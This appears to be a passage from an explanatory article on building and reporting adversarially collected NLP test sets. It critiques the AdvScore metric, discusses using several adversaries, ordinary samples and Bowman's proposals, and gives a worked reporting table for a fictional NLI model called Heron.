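The formula works less well for judging individual questions. Because γ is always positive, higher skill means a better chance of answering every question correctly. If the skilled models have a higher β than the skilled people on a dataset, μ is negative for all its questions, including any that people answer correctly more often. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People got it right 45% of the time and models 17%, yet its AdvScore is −0.365. Sung and colleagues present such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading, but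 the negative score follows from the assumption that a single skill explains all the answers.

The ambiguity penalty, δ, has a related problem. If a question is so ambiguous that skill makes no difference, γ is close to zero and every expert has a predicted chance of about 50% of answering correctly, so δ is also close to zero. The question still scores near zero, but because μ is small and not because δ penalised the ambiguity. In the table, the datasets with the highest κ also have the highest δ, which suggests that δ partly penalises questions for separating people well. AdvScore therefore cannot replace checking the labels.

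### Several adversaries, reported separately

A test set depends less on any one model if it has equal parts written against adversaries from different model families. Reporting a separate score for each part keeps any remaining bias visible. When Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on all their data, RoBERTa averaged 52.2% exact match over the three adversarial test sets and BERT averaged 50.9%. Those averages hide RoBERTa's lower score on the questions written against it. The fairest comparison uses the questions written against BiDAF, which belongs to neither model's family, and RoBERTa led by 2.1 points on those.

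The three datasets in "Beat the AI" cost about $9,000 each. Dividing a fixed number of test questions among several adversaries is cheaper but makes each score noisier. For a model near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points on 1,000 questions and 2.7 points on a third as many.

Adding adversaries does not solve the problems of disputed labels and future models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues also advise against using the adversary to measure a dataset's difficulty. By the same reasoning, researchers should exclude the adversary when they calculate AdvScore.

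### An ordinary sample beside the adversarial one

An ordinary sample of the task estimates average performance and can reveal errors that the adversary did not make. Bowman and Dahl suggest frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark and occasional adversarial competitions.

Such a sample can be hard to find. Bowman and Dahl point out that NLI has no natural source of paired premises and hypotheses. Questions that people type into a product do occur naturally, but they reflect what users think the product can answer.

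The sample must also grow as models improve. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand examples are typically enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of errors, but detecting it takes about 100 times as many examples. They estimate that 500,000 new NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Adversarial collection avoids this cost by discarding easy examples.

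### Bowman's alternative

Bowman proposes to stop using model failures to decide what goes into a test set. Researchers would first work out which kinds of language and subjects the task should cover. Careful workers would then write a representative sample, and others would thoroughly check it. He argues the test sets can be small. Pretrained models no longer need a large training set with every benchmark, and they need less tuning, so there is less risk of fitting them to a small test set.

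Adversarial writing would still help researchers discover what to test. Kovatchev and colleagues fooled their model with a passage about the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show that moved to one theatre in October 1934 and to another on June 13, 1936. Asked where the show was on June 13, 1935, the model named the second theatre. This error suggests a weakness in reasoning about time. Researchers could then commission a range of questions about the order of events and keep them all, whether or not models answer them correctly.

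Kovatchev and colleagues accept that the questions that fooled the model are less likely to come up in ordinary language. They still consider them fair, because people can say and understand unexpected things. That is a good reason to include such questions in a test, but not a good reason to exclude similar ones that one model happened to answer correctly.

Bowman also suggests using unqualified people as the adversary, and cites the reading test QuALITY as an example. If they fail a question that qualified people can answer, the question probably requires the intended skill. Model errors don't affect which questions stay, so this selection does not directly disadvantage any model.

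Small test sets often can't distinguish between models of similar ability. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 1.4 percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found a similar problem when it applied ten tests of social bias to ten leading models. It concludes that a single small benchmark cannot support a ranking of closely matched models, and recommends using much larger question banks, combining many tests, or ranking only models that are far apart.

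Someone also has to decide what counts as representative. Bowman and Dahl warn that expert-written examples tend to focus on phenomena that researchers already study. They favour non-expert writers with some expert guidance, such as a bonus for avoiding overused words. Adversarial writing can add phenomena that the experts overlooked.

### A worked reporting record

Here is a record for Heron, a fictional NLI model, on a fictional benchmark with three adversaries.

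| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adversaries | One model each from families A, B and C; in each case the final checkpoint of the run with seed 1. Heron belongs to family B. |
| Writing rules | Five tries per passage, no skipping, and the same pay and bonus for every adversary |
| Verified error rates | A: 12%; B: 9%; C: 10% |
| Retrained adversaries | With new seeds, they score 22% (A), 19% (B) and 24% (C) on the pairs written against the originals. |
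| Label checks | Three people label each pair without seeing the writer's or the model's label, and at least two must agree with the writer. An expert reread 300 random test pairs and rejected 9. |
| Development set | 2,000 ordinary pairs |
| Settings tried | Six, all compared on the development set |
| Selection rule | Highest development accuracy; the later checkpoint wins a tie |
| Checkpoints compared | 20 in each run |
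| Seeds | Five runs with the chosen settings, all included in the averages |
| Test set | 1,000 pairs per adversary and 2,000 ordinary pairs, unused until the developers had fixed everything above |

The scores are averages over the five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Pairs | Final checkpoint | Selected checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 87.8 (0.3) | 88.7 (0.2) |
| Ordinary test pairs | 87.7 (0.3) | 87.8 (0.3) |
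| Written against A | 55.9 (1.1) | 56.3 (1.2) |
| Written against B | 47.6 (1.0) | 47.2 (1.3) |
| Written against C | 54.8 (1.2) | 55.1 (1.0) |

The selected checkpoint beats the final one by 0.9 points on the development set but by only 0.1 on ordinary test pairs, so most of the apparent gain was probably luck. Publishing every checkpoint's development-set answers would let readers apply RULER.

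Heron scores about eight points lower on the pairs written against its own family. Those pairs may be harder for every model, or Heron may share the adversary's weaknesses. Scores from models in other families would help distinguish these explanations. The pairs written against C are the fairest choice for comparing Heron with a model from family A. The brackets show only the variation between training runs. The limited number of test pairs adds a standard error of about 1.6 points to each adversarial score.

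A published plan makes it easier to verify that the test set was untouched. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, publishes its plan in advance. Before running any model, its organisers freeze the questions and add a dated list of the systems they will test. They also keep at least half of the questions generated from their templates permanently private. Heron's developers could do the same, but if they change the model in response to its test scores, the test set becomes development data and they need a new one for the next version.
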